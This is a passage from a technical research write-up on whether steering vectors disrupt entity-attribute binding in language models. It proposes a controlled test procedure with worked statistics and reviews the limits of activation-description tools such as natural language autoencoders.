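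A text version needs a similar correction, because a fabricated attribute can match another entity's by chance and look like a swap. If a passage gives n entities different attributes from a pool of N, a random wrong attribute from the pool belongs to another entity with probability (n − 1)/(N − 1). With 100 possible attributes, this is about 1% for two entities and 19% for twenty.

Pairing errors also occur in image search. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) counts retrieved pictures that show the right attributes on the wrong objects, and colour accounts for 42.2% of the mismatched attributes. Adding vectors for the mismatched attributes lowered the search's success score from 0.230 to 0.144. This suggests that adding a vector for the right attribute can fail to attach it to the right object. However, CLIP compresses a whole description into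 one vector, so the result is weak evidence about language models, which keep a separate vector for each token.

### Controls for a vector's other effects

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts*, come closest to the kind of test needed for steering vectors. They studied who does what to whom in sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer", and added vectors meant to change which person the model names as the one who acted. In the largest Gemma model they tested, the strongest vector clearly shifted the answers. It also changed, by 0.18 on a log-odds scale, the gap between sentences where the doctor acts and those where the doctor is acted on. But a vector of the same length for a person who wasn't in the sentence changed the gap by 0.22, so the change wasn't specific to the people in the sentence.

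In another experiment, they removed ten directions from the residual stream and subtracted the harm to ordinary recall from the harm to binding:

binding-specific loss = (fall in binding margin / original binding margin) − (fall in recall margin / original recall margin)

The margin is the model's average preference for the right answer over the wrong one, in log-odds. The recall questions asked which participant matched a professional cue, and the model could answer them without knowing who acted. At the person's own token, the loss was 0.275 in the largest Gemma model, compared with 0.006 for random directions. A smaller Gemma model had a similar loss of 0.273, but random directions also produced a loss of 0.101, and the recall and binding questions failed the study's check for similar difficulty. Dawlah and colleagues therefore don't count that result as evidence of binding damage. A Qwen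 model showed almost no loss.

### A proposed test

The procedure proposed below combines these methods with the controls from the earlier experiments. No published study appears to have used it on ordinary steering vectors.

1. Write passages that assign random attributes to 2, 5, 10 and 20 entities. Reuse each passage with the pairings rearranged, so that a preference for a particular word can't look like a binding error. Add some passages that contradict well-known facts, as in the Colosseum example, to detect answers from memory.
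2. Ask about every entity, with each question in a separate run. Ask in both directions ("Where does Bob live?" and "Who lives in Thailand?"), because the two can use different mechanisms. Add recall questions of similar difficulty that don't depend on the pairing, such as which of two countries the passage mentions.
3. Run all the questions without steering, then with the vector at several strengths. Include the strengths that produce the intended behaviour, and report each one relative to the length of the residual stream.
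4. Repeat the steered runs with several matched-norm random vectors and with steering vectors of the same length for unrelated behaviours. Random vectors alone are too weak a control.
5. Add the vector during the passage only, during the question only, and throughout. For the passage-only runs, keep the stored keys and values and remove the vector before the question.
6. Sort the errors into swap errors, remembered facts, fabrications and incoherent text. Count refusals and omissions separately. For swaps, record which entity the attribute came from and how far away it was in the list.
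7. Measure fluency on separate open-ended prompts.

Testers could also run propositional probes on the two-entity passages, using the one-country-per-person constraint and new thresholds for steered activations. Forecasts of a vector's side effects might help them choose which vectors to test first, but can't replace the test.

Based on the earlier experiments, different causes should leave different patterns:

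| Cause | Expected errors | Comparison that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Tags pushed together | swaps, with accuracy falling towards guessing | errors remain when the vector is present only during the passage |
| Tags exchanged | swaps on nearly every question | with two entities, accuracy falls far below 50% |
| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms weakened | swaps with neighbours | errors concentrate in the middle of long lists |
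| Query shifted | the same one or two attributes for every question | errors occur when the vector is present only during the question |
| Memory preferred over the passage | remembered facts | answers about invented entities stay correct |
| Vector's topic added to the answer | fabrications from that topic | recall questions show the same words |
| General damage | all four kinds of error | recall and fluency fall too |

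A vector can have several of these effects at once. A swap that appears only when the vector is present during the question doesn't prove that the lookup failed, because the model may have retrieved Thailand and then given another word a higher probability. Activation patching at the last token could test this.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose a concision vector lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%, with 500 questions in each condition. All the numbers in this example are invented.

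| Answer | No steering | Concision vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 475 | 450 | 473 |
| Swap error | 10 | 32 | 11 |
| Remembered fact | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Fabrication | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Incoherent text | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If the questions are independent, the standard error of the fall in accuracy is

√(0.95 × 0.05/500 + 0.90 × 0.10/500) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points. The fall of 5 points is three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Swap errors rose from 2% to 6.4% while the other errors hardly changed, which points to binding. The same fall in accuracy with 22 extra fabrications would point elsewhere.

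Both conditions use the same questions, so one can also compare their answers one question at a time. If 35 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference would be only about 1.3 points.

But questions about the same passage may fail together. If the 500 questions came from 25 passages with 20 questions each, and the correlation within a passage was 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large. The standard error would grow from 1.7 points to about 2.8, so a fall of 5 points would no longer be convincing. Using more passages helps more than asking more questions about each one. Xu and colleagues account for this kind of correlation by resampling whole photographs when they calculate their intervals. The full test also makes dozens of comparisons across vectors, strengths and list lengths, so a few will look significant by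 chance. It is best to choose the main comparison in advance and confirm any surprising results on new passages.

### Why perplexity and general exams can miss the damage

Perplexity is a poor test for binding damage because it is based on the average prediction error over all the tokens in a text, and few of those tokens depend on binding. Suppose one token in 200 does, and steering cuts the probability of the correct token there from 0.95 to 0.05. The error at that token rises by ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, so the average over 200 tokens rises by about 0.015. Perplexity would increase by only 1.5%, even though the model would get nearly every binding question wrong. Measuring perplexity on the model's own answers is no better, because a swap error is just as fluent as a correct answer.

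General exams, which early steering studies used as their check, have the same problem. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested vectors at eleven strengths on MMLU and found only small losses within the useful range. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the model even scored slightly higher with two of the vectors at some non-zero strengths. If one exam question in 20 depended on keeping two entities apart, and steering made the model miss a quarter of those it had answered correctly without steering, the total score would fall by at most 1.25 points.

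### Tools that describe activations in words

A tool that described what the steered model has recorded about Bob would make this easier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models that come close to this. One model turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Texts that lead to better reconstructions receive higher rewards.

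This reward does not require the text to be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained such tools for three models and checked their claims against the source passages. As reconstruction improved during training, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so these figures alone don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

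Confabulation is a bigger concern. For four tools released by Anthropic, the passage contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a Qwen tool's explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". If a tool invented a name like these when describing a steered activation, the name could easily be mistaken for a binding error.

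The explanations still contain real information. Another model, given only the text from the released tools, answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the source, such as its topic or tense. Lek and colleagues also compared explanations of closely matched passages, such as "Alice lends Bob a book" and "Bob lends Alice a book". Training made these explanations easier to tell apart, though the score covers twelve kinds of question, not only who did what. Their alternative training method, Flow-NLA, kept most of the usefulness and lowered the share of unsupported claims, but only to between 61% and 73%.

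Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Zhang and Turner (2026) give an example in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*. A tool that started from implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as the other tools, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

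Training a tool to match the passage reduces false claims but could make the tool miss the effects of steering. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded correct claims about the text during a short final phase of training. Accuracy improved, but the tool became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added with steering vectors. If steering has made the model represent Bob as living in France, a correct description of the activations contradicts the passage, so checking it against the passage, as Lek and colleagues do, would count it as a confabulation.

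Some simpler tools list the words that an activation represents most strongly, but these lists may leave out the pairing entirely. Dawlah and colleagues could tell who acted and who was acted on with 98% to 99% accuracy from the full residual stream at the end of the sentence. Accuracy was only 57% to 59% from the part that such a tool uses, slightly worse than from a random subspace of the same size.

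Descriptions of activations in words can suggest what to test, but they can't establish that a vector has damaged binding. Anyone using them should generate many descriptions of the same tokens with no steering, with the steering vector and with random vectors. A judge who doesn't know which condition produced each description should then record every entity-attribute pairing it states. If a wrong pairing such as "Bob lives in France" appears as often without the steering vector as with it, the error more likely comes from the tool that writes the descriptions than from the vector.
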